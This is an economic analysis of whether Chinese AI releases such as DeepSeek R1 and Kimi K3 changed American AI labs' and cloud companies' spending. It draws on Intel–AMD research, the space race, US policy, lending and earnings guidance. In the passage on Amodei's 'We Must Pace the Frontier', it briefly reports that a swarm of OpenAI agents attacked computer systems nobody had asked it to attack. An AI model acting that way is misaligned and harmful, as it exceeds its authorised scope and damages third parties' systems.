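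If the American pattern held for AI, Chinese competition would have little effect on Microsoft or Google, which are profitable and have a lot of capital per worker, but it would hurt weaker companies that depend on borrowing. The European study is less relevant than it seems, because European firms had a large technological lead over their Chinese rivals at the time. Imports from other rich countries, whose products were presumably closer in quality, had no significant effect on European innovation. K3 was close in quality to the best American models, so in that respect it is more like those imports than like a cheap Chinese shirt.

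### Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers between 1993 and 2004. Intel was usually ahead, but AMD narrowed the gap with its K6 chip in 1997 and caught up in 2000 with the Athlon. Their rivalry is the closest case to a leader in a costly technology facing one follower.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, used quarterly data on prices, sales, processor speeds and R&D budgets to estimate how much buyers valued speed and how much progress each company made for its R&D spending. They then calculated what would have happened if AMD had never existed.

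| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Industry R&D spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million |
| Yearly gain in top processor speed | 55% | 58% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 |

Without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster, measured in steps of processor speed, and spent twice as much on R&D as the two companies spent together. Spending would have risen much more than the pace of innovation because AMD got more progress per dollar than Intel, and because each extra dollar adds less than the one before. For a claim about budgets, the doubling matters more than the small change in innovation, and it goes against the idea that a rival makes the leader spend more.

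The explanation is that processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel without AMD would have competed mainly with its own old chips. It would have had to offer a big improvement to persuade people to upgrade, and could have charged a high price for it.

However, a world without AMD differs from one in which AMD is further behind. The model also shows how a leader's effort changes with the gap between two otherwise identical firms, which depends on spillovers, meaning how much a trailing firm gains from the leader's progress. At the spillover level Goettler and Gordon estimated, the leader's effort falls as the follower catches up, because the two firms often swap places and losing the lead is not a disaster.

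Without spillovers, the leader tries harder as the follower approaches, and hardest when the follower is one step, or 20% in speed, behind. But if the follower falls far enough behind, it gives up, and the leader reduces its effort too. The lead is worth far more without spillovers, because a firm that loses it may never get it back. In the reported comparison, the gap in value between leader and follower is over $300 billion without spillovers and $75 billion with them.

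Distillation and published research are spillovers in this sense, and both help Chinese labs catch up. The model implies that if there is a lot of copying, American labs would ease off as the gap narrows. If they block distillation, a follower that still gets close should worry them more, because they would find it harder to retake the lead. The defences that American labs put up in 2026 could therefore strengthen the link between the gap and spending while also widening the gap.

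Other features of the market could reverse the main result. Two competing firms innovate more than one if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if enough first-time buyers keep arriving, since a single seller then has less need to win upgrades. AI has many new customers, and some of them paid double for GPT-6 Astra, so both conditions may hold. But AI customers pay for use and don't own the model, which may be closer to buying a processor that wears out quickly. When Goettler and Gordon made processors wear out faster in their model, innovation fell with one firm and fell more with two.

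The study also tested what would happen if AMD were shut out of part of the market. Innovation was highest, 4.8% above its actual rate, when AMD could not reach half of the buyers. With AMD shut out completely, it was 4.2% above. If the same held for AI, keeping Chinese models out of all American businesses would slightly speed up innovation, and keeping them out of only half would speed it up slightly more.

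All of these results come from a model, because there is no data on how Intel would have behaved without AMD. The model is meant to match 15 facts about the industry using seven estimated parameters, and a formal statistical test rejects it, as often happens with models of this kind. It puts Intel level with or ahead of AMD in 93% of quarters, while the real figure was 83%. The raw data weakly support the model, since both companies tended to improve their chips more after quarters in which the gap was wide, but that pattern could be due to chance.

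### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a warhead to the US, and politicians in Washington began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Within a year the US had created NASA, the military research agency now called DARPA, and a large program of federal aid for science education.

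Military spending rose much less at first, from about $47 billion in fiscal 1958 to about $50 billion in fiscal 1961. President Dwight Eisenhower had secret photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted that the missile gap existed. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and after taking office in 1961 he asked Congress for several increases in defence spending. It rose to about $52 billion in fiscal 1962, partly because of the 1961 Berlin crisis.

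Mistaken forecasts that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years helped to start an American missile build-up. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, but the build-up continued, and the US had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967.

The space budget reacted more strongly, but it took longer. NASA spent about $0.4 billion in fiscal 1960 and $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, nearly 15 times as much. Most of the increase came after Kennedy proposed landing astronauts on the Moon in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. By fiscal 1969, the year of the landing, spending had fallen by more than a quarter. The US had overtaken the Soviet Union by then, which fits the idea that a leader relaxes once it is clearly in front. But NASA had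 also finished most of the expensive construction, and the government was also paying for the Vietnam War, which left less money for space.

The space race is the clearest case of a rival's progress raising a budget, but it differs from the AI race in two ways. Americans thought they were behind, at least in rockets, whereas the claim about AI is about a leader whose lead is shrinking. Soviet success also took no customers from NASA. A government that fears falling behind can raise taxes or borrow, whereas a rival's progress may also reduce an AI lab's revenue.

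### Applying this to AI budgets

Studies of R&D apply to AI better than studies of patents do, because AI labs spend a large part of their research budgets on compute. Intel's R&D budget, by contrast, was separate from its spending on factories. If AI labs increased R&D as level firms did in the laboratory experiment, that could lead cloud companies to increase their capital spending.

AMD learned from Intel but sold its chips at a profit, and Chinese exporters also charged for their goods. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it gives the model away, and the leading American labs can learn from it too. In the Intel model, only the trailing firm benefits from spillovers. Open release therefore probably weakens the incentive to spend by more than the Intel estimates suggest.

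Intel also had only one serious rival, whereas the American labs already compete closely with one another. If that competition had already pushed them past the top of the inverted U, a Chinese competitor would lead them to do less research. The British data can't show whether this has happened, because they measure competition by profit margins, which are a poor guide to how hard young labs compete when they are spending heavily to grow.

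The studies of Chinese imports also measure responses over several years. The American team compared eight-year periods and the European team mostly five-year ones, and the estimated effect on European patents was largest after three years. If AI labs reacted to DeepSeek R1 at that pace, the effect would peak in early 2028, though companies can change their spending guidance much sooner.

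## How governments and investors pass on the pressure

The US government funded the American response to Soviet progress in the space race, but private companies pay for nearly all American AI data centres. A Chinese advance can therefore affect their budgets through Washington only if officials respond by making data centres cheaper, faster or more profitable to build. Lenders and shareholders can also change the cost of building. Washington's policies mostly increase spending, though so far by less than its announcements suggest, while nervous investors can reduce it.

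### Permits, land and power

On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, President Donald Trump announced a venture called Stargate with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. He said it would invest at least $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, according to Just Security.

The Stargate plan was much older than R1. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* traces it to the Biden years and says the news site The Information first reported it in March 2024. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas*. Epoch AI found 0.6 gigawatts running in Abilene, out of more than 9 gigawatts planned across seven sites by 2029.

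On 27 January, as American technology shares fell sharply, Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer 2025). He also welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper method "because you don't have to spend as much money", according to Business Standard, and raised the possibility of tariffs on foreign-made chips, which would have made data centres more expensive. His first response therefore gave companies reasons both to spend more and to spend less.

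The administration's main policy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, also originated before the alarm. Trump ordered it on 23 January, three days after R1's release but four days before he commented on the model. *America's AI Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and states that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

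On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists loans, grants and tax incentives for projects including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. According to Akin's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025), the order replaced one that President Joe Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, six days before R1's release. Biden's order had also aimed to get data centres built quickly, partly on federal land, so R1 may have added urgency to an effort that was already under way.

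Faster permits may only bring spending forward. Loans and tax breaks are more likely to add to total spending, because they can make an otherwise unprofitable project worth building.

Washington has delivered little of either so far. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations in August 2026 and judged that agencies had produced a finished public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Two data-centre projects had entered a federal fast-track permit programme, and the Department of Energy had chosen four federal sites from a list of 16 it drew up before the plan. The audit could not attribute any completed data centres, added megawatts or measurably shorter waits to the plan. The department also offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, about 0.25% of what the four big companies plan to spend on capital projects in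 2026.

### What the labs asked for

AI labs encouraged Washington to see AI as a race with China. The government invited comments on the Action Plan in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI replied on 13 March. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) quotes its reply: "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing." OpenAI asked the government to consider banning Chinese models and to apply the fair-use doctrine to AI, which would let labs train on copyrighted work without permission.

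Some of these ideas predate R1. OpenAI (2025) described its proposals as building on its Economic Blueprint, which it published a week before R1 came out. That October, in another letter to the White House, it argued that keeping the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy, and praised a federal move to streamline the state-by-state processes that hold up energy projects.

*Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, dated 6 March 2025, asked for stricter chip controls and for infrastructure to supply 50 gigawatts of power, about 4% of US grid capacity. At S&P Global's estimate of $25–30 billion per gigawatt, filling that capacity with data centres would cost $1.25–1.5 trillion, roughly two years of the four big companies' 2026 budgets. When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations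 reflected its submission. The similarity doesn't show that Anthropic changed the government's mind, since Biden's order had already favoured faster building.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gain from cheap electricity and from limits on Chinese rivals, so their warnings about China are weak evidence of how worried they are. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership greatly overstated, but still argued that its progress made chip controls more important. The Action Plan supported chip controls, as he had, but encouraged open-weight models, so OpenAI did not get the ban it wanted.

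### Kimi K3 and the effort to widen the lead

Washington was already considering action on open models when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The day before, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official had hinted at further executive action on China-related concerns. Chip controls dated from October 2022, and a May 2026 memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

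K3 made the discussion much more urgent. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions on foreign companies that stole American intellectual property. A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted Nvidia servers, some of them in Thailand. Some experts doubted Fable could have been K3's main source, because the two models came out so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' use of the restricted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

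Officials then discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against them. This split fits the companies' interests, since Microsoft and Google can earn money by hosting Chinese open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run any model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to the Chinese models. A group of 179 start-ups also asked the White House not to take away their cheaper options. The administration shelved the bans and turned to making American models more competitive.

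NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that the administration had avoided sanctions over distillation, partly because Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in many high-tech products. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. If the US tried to widen its lead with measures harsh enough to provoke retaliation, its data centres could become slower and more expensive to build.

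If such policies did work, their effect on spending would depend on which other developers were competing. In the two-firm contest, tighter controls that halved the effective spending of a rival short of chips, from 2% of the prize to 1%, would cut the leader's spending by about a quarter. The leader's spending would stay the same only if the controls also made the prize 73% larger, for example by keeping Western customers away from Chinese models.

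When three American firms and one Chinese firm are evenly matched, the result reverses, and shutting out the Chinese firm raises American spending by about 19%. The American labs are closely matched, so effective chip controls would probably raise American spending slightly.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei also wants a larger lead, but his reason is that it would let American labs slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had convinced him. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed independent evaluators inside each lab, then limits agreed among labs in democratic countries, and finally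 an attempt to coordinate with China.

The American lead limits the second step. Amodei reasons that if labs in democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible" and asks governments to withhold advanced chips from China, stop chip smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation.

If American labs are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese labs keep theirs, the lead is gone after a year. The American labs will have reached that point only six months later than they would have at full speed. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. On these assumptions, gaining that much time would take a lead of a year or two, but estimates of the lead for late 2026 range from three to nine months.

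Chinese labs might not keep their pace, however, because they distill American models and copy methods that American labs have proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American labs. If American labs held back each new model for six more months, Chinese labs would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap could stay about the same or even grow.

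Pacing would probably first affect research, where Anthropic uses most of its compute. Its payments to cloud companies would not fall as quickly, because most of its contracts are binding.

Slower research need not mean a smaller national build-out. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that having about nine times as much AI compute as China matters more to the US than a lead of a few months in models. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could give up some of that speed and use the spare chips for safety work or for customers. But a country that relies on having more compute has to keep buying it, so on this view a wider gap in models would affect how companies use their chips more than how many they buy.

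Amodei's follow-up essay makes a smaller build-out look even less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Trump opposes any slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Kumari (2026) in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*.

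*Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei for asking the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage, which is what Amodei fears. In the model, the way out is for the follower to become more worried about a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't help. If so, chip controls could enlarge the lead without making a pause any safer, and American labs would have no more reason to cut research spending.

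Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, has a more basic objection. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies seemed to aim for a larger lead without any set limit. Amodei's argument partly answers the question, because a lab that wants to delay by a year needs a lead of about a year. But he does not say how long a delay would be enough, and a lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point.

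Qian thinks that people fear China more than the measurements justify because they confuse the quality of models with other things, such as talent, data, electricity and the spread of open models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. On this view, the Action Plan's comparison of the two countries' grids is a poor guide to who will lead in AI. American data centres may still need more power regardless of competition with China, since the Wilson Center notes that industry leaders call energy a growing bottleneck.

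Official statements support Qian's point. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays a clip of Bessent saying that China trails "substantially", then one of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warning that the US can't lose the "AI arms race". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Days after K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks", while thezvi put it at four months or more. Sacks told people to stop the "Kimi Panic".

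If Qian is right, political pressure to build rises when a Chinese model does well and doesn't ease when American labs pull ahead again. Permits and federal loans would then stay in place even when the gap widens, and company accounts would look much the same as if the gap had no effect.

### What lenders and shareholders can do

A cheap rival of nearly equal quality threatens the profits that AI companies expect to use to repay their debts, so lenders charge them higher interest rates. Suppose a lender can earn 4% without risk and is considering a one-year loan of $100. The table shows the interest rate it must charge to earn the same on average.

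| Chance that the borrower fails | Amount recovered if it does | Interest rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 | 4.4% |
| 3% | $60 | 5.4% |
| 3% | $40 | 6.0% |
| 5% | $40 | 7.4% |

The amount recovered depends largely on what the chips and buildings are worth to someone else. It could fall if cheaper models reduced demand for compute, though the 2026 capacity shortage has made that less likely.

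Higher rates alone probably wouldn't stop many projects. For a gigawatt of capacity that costs $27.5 billion, the middle of S&P Global's range, going from the first row to the third would add about $420 million a year in interest. Servers and networking make up about $18 billion of that cost if Google's ratio applies. If they pay for themselves in three years, as Amazon roughly expects, they bring in $6 billion a year. Lenders have more reason to worry about whether that $6 billion will arrive, and they may refuse the loan if they have serious doubts.

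Selling shares becomes more expensive too. A lab worth $500 billion that raises $20 billion gives new investors 3.8% of the company. If a rival's release halves the lab's value, it has to give up 7.4% for the same money. A one-day fall in share prices takes no cash from a company, so it matters only if the price stays low until the company needs to sell shares, or if the fall makes lenders more cautious.

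For years, the big companies could ignore much of this pressure because they paid for data centres from their own profits. Paying that way is becoming harder. *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, fell 91% to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 28% over the year, but spending grew faster. K3 could not have caused the fall because it came out after the quarter ended. In October, The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Meta and Alphabet into negative free cash flow, so they now have to draw on savings or outside money to keep building at this pace.

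Much of the outside money comes from bonds. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, equal to about 40% of the four big companies' planned capital spending. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI producing the expected profits. If cheap Chinese models cut Anthropic's revenue, for example, Google and Amazon could lose money both as investors in Anthropic and as its suppliers, and Anthropic's lenders could lose money at the same time.

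The strongest borrowers could still raise money after K3. Meta announced its El Paso venture with BlackRock that month, though the terms were probably settled earlier. In August, Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to set up companies that would finance computing equipment, according to Wilson Center. The $63 billion deal to buy chips for Anthropic followed in October, after lenders had had three months to consider K3. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly, so these deals are weak evidence of how lenders would treat weaker borrowers.

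Washington could offset some of the investors' caution. A federal loan costs a builder less than a private one after a bad month for AI shares, and news of a Chinese advance makes such loans easier to defend in Congress. The July 2025 order allows for them, but the Wilson Center found much less evidence of agencies providing money than of new programmes and guidance.

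## Spending plans before and after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft update their spending plans on quarterly investor calls, so we can check whether the plans changed after a Chinese lab suddenly narrowed the gap. If a close rival makes American companies spend more, their spending guidance should rise faster than usual on the next calls, especially at Alphabet and Meta, which want their own models to lead. If cheap rivals reduce the return on new data centres, guidance should stall or fall, and companies should drop projects. If customers, American rivals and supply set the budgets, guidance should follow cloud orders, deliveries and prices, regardless of when Chinese labs release models.

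Capital spending guidance rose after both DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. But the companies had signalled higher spending for 2025 before R1 came out, and Amazon attributed more than half of the July 2026 increase to more expensive memory chips. The biggest increase of the period came in early 2026, shortly after American labs had widened their lead to almost nine points on Epoch AI's index.

### January and February 2025

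The order of events matters here, because Microsoft and Meta had announced their plans before investors reacted to R1.

| Date (2025) | Event | Could R1 have shaped it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft plans about $80 billion for AI data centres in its accounting year to June 2025 | No |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | – |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate | No, the plan is older |
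| 24 January | Zuckerberg announces $60–65 billion for 2025 | Very unlikely |
| 27 January | American technology shares fall sharply | Yes |
| 29 January | Microsoft and Meta stand by their plans | Yes, but the numbers stay the same |
| 4 February | Alphabet announces about $75 billion for 2025 | Possibly |
| 6 February | Amazon announces about $100 billion for 2025 | Possibly |

Meta announced its capital spending budget of more than $60 billion four days after R1's release. A company needs longer than that to draw up a budget of this size, and Meta had already told investors in October 2024 to expect significant growth in capital spending in 2025.

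Alphabet is the company most likely to have changed its spending plans because of R1. Analysts had expected it to spend about $58 billion in 2025, and fifteen days after R1's release it announced $75 billion. But its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had said in October 2024, three months before R1, that spending would rise again in 2025, though probably by a smaller percentage than in 2024. The $75 billion budget fits that forecast, since it was 42% more than Alphabet spent in 2024, when its spending grew by about 65%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also said in October 2024 that he expected Amazon to spend more in 2025.

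On the calls on 29 January, two days after the news, Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what DeepSeek's methods meant for infrastructure spending, though he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected spending to keep growing in the fiscal year that began in July 2025, but more slowly than in the year before. Neither announced extra spending.

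### How investors reacted to R1

Investors reacted much more strongly than the companies did. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion.

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from the movement of the market. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, often using data from several months before the event, and attribute the rest of its move on the day to the news. A rougher version subtracts the market's move from the share's. On 27 January, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%.

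| Company | Change on 27 January | Change after subtracting the market's |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −15.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −2.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | +1.7% |
| Meta | +1.9% | +3.4% |

Nvidia's shares fell far more than those of the companies that buy its AI chips, and Meta's and Amazon's shares rose. Investors may have believed that AI would soon need fewer chips. Some changed their minds quickly, and Nvidia's shares recovered about 9% the next day.

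We can't be sure which news caused the fall. R1 had been available for a week by then, and investors were probably alarmed by the weekend's news that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Technology shares also tend to move together, so five companies on one day provide little more evidence than one company.

Share prices reflect expected profits rather than budgets. In the simple two-firm contest, the leader's expected profit falls as the rival improves, even though the leader spends more. A fall in Alphabet's shares would therefore be consistent with Chinese competition either raising or cutting spending. The fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January is more informative. Nvidia would gain from a spending race, so the fall suggests that investors expected less spending.

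### What the companies went on to spend

Journalists added up the four companies' spending plans for 2025 to as much as $320 billion, using the top of Meta's range. The four spent $410 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). That is 28% more than planned.

Part of the difference comes from comparing unlike things. Microsoft's $80 billion was for AI data centres in a year that ended in June 2025, while the $118 billion in the table of past spending covers everything it bought in the calendar year. The other three companies planned to spend up to $240 billion and spent about $299 billion, or 25% more. (Amazon's share of that includes a few billion dollars of finance leases that its plan left out.)

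Budgets grew after R1, but the companies added the money in steps over the rest of the year, which makes it hard to credit R1 with the increase. Meta raised its spending range in April, and Alphabet and Amazon raised theirs in July and October. In October Alphabet forecast $91–93 billion, against the $80.67 billion analysts expected, according to CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025). By then American labs were pulling ahead again.

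According to Bespoke Investment Group, a research firm cited in the same article, the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew by more than 22% in the third quarter of 2025, the same pace as in the second. The American lead mostly shrank during the second quarter and mostly grew during the third. But spending in any one quarter reflects earlier orders, so we wouldn't expect it to follow the gap closely.

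### Microsoft's cancelled leases

In February 2025, a month after R1, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases with at least two data-centre operators, for a couple of hundred megawatts in total. In March they reported that Microsoft had dropped projects in the US and Europe that would have used about two gigawatts. Many investors took this as a sign that the boom was ending, and it looked like what we would expect if R1 had made data centres a poor investment.

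The dates don't fit that explanation well, because TD Cowen's March report covered the previous six months and some of the withdrawals probably came before R1. Its analysts attributed the withdrawals largely to Microsoft's decision not to take on some of OpenAI's extra training work. On 21 January, Microsoft had also given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with compute, keeping only the right to match other suppliers' offers for new capacity. The analysts also said Google and Meta had taken over some of what Microsoft dropped, so part of the spending moved to other companies.

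Microsoft said at the time that its $80 billion plan still stood. Its capital spending fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to $24.2 billion, $34.9 billion and $37.5 billion over the next three quarters. If R1 reduced Microsoft's spending, the effect was small and lasted a few months at most.

### July 2026

All four companies held calls with investors within two weeks of Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026.

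| Company | Date of call | Earlier plan for 2026 | New plan | Change at the midpoint | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 22 July | $180–190 billion | $195–205 billion | +$15 billion | Faster delivery of capacity to meet demand |
| Microsoft | 29 July | About $190 billion | About $175 billion | None, apart from lease accounting | – |
| Meta | 29 July | $125–145 billion | $130–145 billion | +$2.5 billion | None |
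| Amazon | 30 July | About $200 billion | About $220 billion | +$20 billion | Higher memory prices |

The increases add up to $37.5 billion, about 5% of the earlier total.

Amazon's $20 billion increase is the largest of them. Jassy said that higher memory costs had pushed the figure up, according to StatementDog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Mint reported in April that memory prices had skyrocketed, so the rise began before K3. Amazon could have kept to $200 billion and bought fewer servers. Its choice to pay more for roughly the same equipment suggests that it wanted the capacity badly, but doesn't show whether the urgency came from its customers or its rivals.

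Microsoft's plan did not really change. It dated from April, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026), and in July Microsoft (2026) said that lease accounting explained the whole drop to $175 billion.

That leaves Alphabet, which held its earnings call six days after K3 came out, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026). In StatementDog's transcript, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Ashkenazi attributed most of the increase to suppliers and builders delivering capacity sooner. K3's release could not have sped up those deliveries within six days.

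Alphabet's accounts fit this explanation. The company spent $44.9 billion in the second quarter and $51.4 billion in the third. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that it would need to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. But larger orders would produce the same pattern, so the accounts aren't proof that faster delivery was the reason.

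Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did describe one way rivals affect Google's use of compute. He said on the same call that Google starts with "what it takes to continue AGI development at the frontier", which depends on how the frontier moves, and then divides the rest among its products and cloud customers. But K3 was three points behind the best American model when it came out, so it didn't move the frontier. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta had also released new models that month. When an analyst asked about keeping up and compared Google with "some of the other leading labs", Pichai answered that competing at the next frontier would take a much larger model, Gemini 4. Even if fear of falling behind added to Alphabet's budget, we couldn't separate K3's share from OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

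### Can we believe the reasons?

Companies choose what to tell investors. Many investors worried about overspending in 2026, and unmet customer demand was a more reassuring reason to spend than fear of a start-up in Beijing. UncoverAlpha, an investor's newsletter, found the four companies' messages in July so similar that they felt coordinated. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, to emphasize Chinese competition, when it warned the White House about DeepSeek in 2025.

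Every buyer can see memory prices, so Amazon could hardly have invented the rise in prices, although we can't tell whether it accounts for the full $20 billion. Business Standard attributes part of Meta's April increase in planned spending to rising component prices, while Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company had underestimated how much compute it would need. Alphabet's explanation is harder to check because outsiders can't see when it placed its orders.

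### What executives said about open models

On Meta's July call, Wells Fargo analyst Kenneth Gawrelski asked Zuckerberg whether the spread of open-weight models meant Meta no longer needed to develop its own frontier models. Zuckerberg said "no is the basic answer" because "right now the open source models are not as strong as the frontier models."

This reason would disappear if open models caught up completely, so Zuckerberg's answer gives some support to the view that a narrowing gap reduces spending, at least at a company that builds models mainly for its own products.

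But he also gave reasons that don't depend on the gap. He thought it risky to rely on other companies' models, because those companies might change course or governments might restrict them. He also said that Meta could make its products better and more efficient by controlling everything from the data centre to the model. He doubted that a few points on a benchmark capture how models differ, since each has its own strengths. An executive who thinks this way would probably not change a budget because K3 came within three points of the leader.

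Li told investors that Meta could use its planned capacity whether or not its models were at the frontier, because it has 3.6 billion users and millions of business customers. She added that being at the frontier would open new markets, which might require more compute. So at least part of Meta's future spending depends on how well its models compete. Meta did not say how large that part is, and its 2026 spending plan rose by only $2.5 billion at the midpoint.

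Amazon and Microsoft seem to care less about owning the best model. Jassy thinks Amazon's cloud business can be very successful without a frontier model of its own, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that more and more companies were interested in open models, which Amazon sells alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. When asked about open and closed models on Microsoft's July call, chief executive Satya Nadella said customers should be able to swap the model underneath their software at any time, as tbreak's *Microsoft is done pretending it isn’t competing with its own AI partners* reports.

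In October Nadella said Microsoft aims for its own models to match the leading ones within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost (transcript in *Microsoft Corporation*, 2026). That would leave Microsoft about as far behind the frontier as most estimates put Chinese labs in 2026. Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, had grown tenfold in a year.

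Amazon and Microsoft plan to spend about $390 billion in 2026, more than half of the $720–740 billion that the four companies expect to spend. If their executives mean what they say, a stronger Chinese model affects the two companies' spending mainly through what customers and labs order, and very little through their own desire to lead.

### Eight rounds of guidance compared

Companies raise their guidance so often that an increase after a Chinese release proves little by itself. The table compares eight rounds of earnings calls with how the American lead was changing in the months before, using the phases set out earlier. It leaves out Microsoft, whose accounting year and lease changes make its figures hard to compare. The last column uses the midpoint of each range.

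| Calls | American lead before the calls | Alphabet ($bn) | Amazon ($bn) | Meta ($bn) | Change in the combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Narrowing (R1) | 75 | 100 | 60–65 | First plan for 2025, 35% above 2024 spending |
| April–May 2025 | Widening | 75 | 100 | 64–72 | +2% |
| July 2025 | Narrowing | 85 | 118 | 66–72 | +12% |
| October 2025 | Widening | 91–93 | 125 | 70–72 | +6% |
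| January–February 2026 | Widening until December | 175–185 | 200 | 115–135 | First plan for 2026, 69% above 2025 spending |
| April 2026 | Narrowing | 180–190 | 200 | 125–145 | +3% |
| July 2026 | Narrowing (K3) | 195–205 | 220 | 130–145 | +7% |
| October 2026 | Widening in points | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | Less than +1% |

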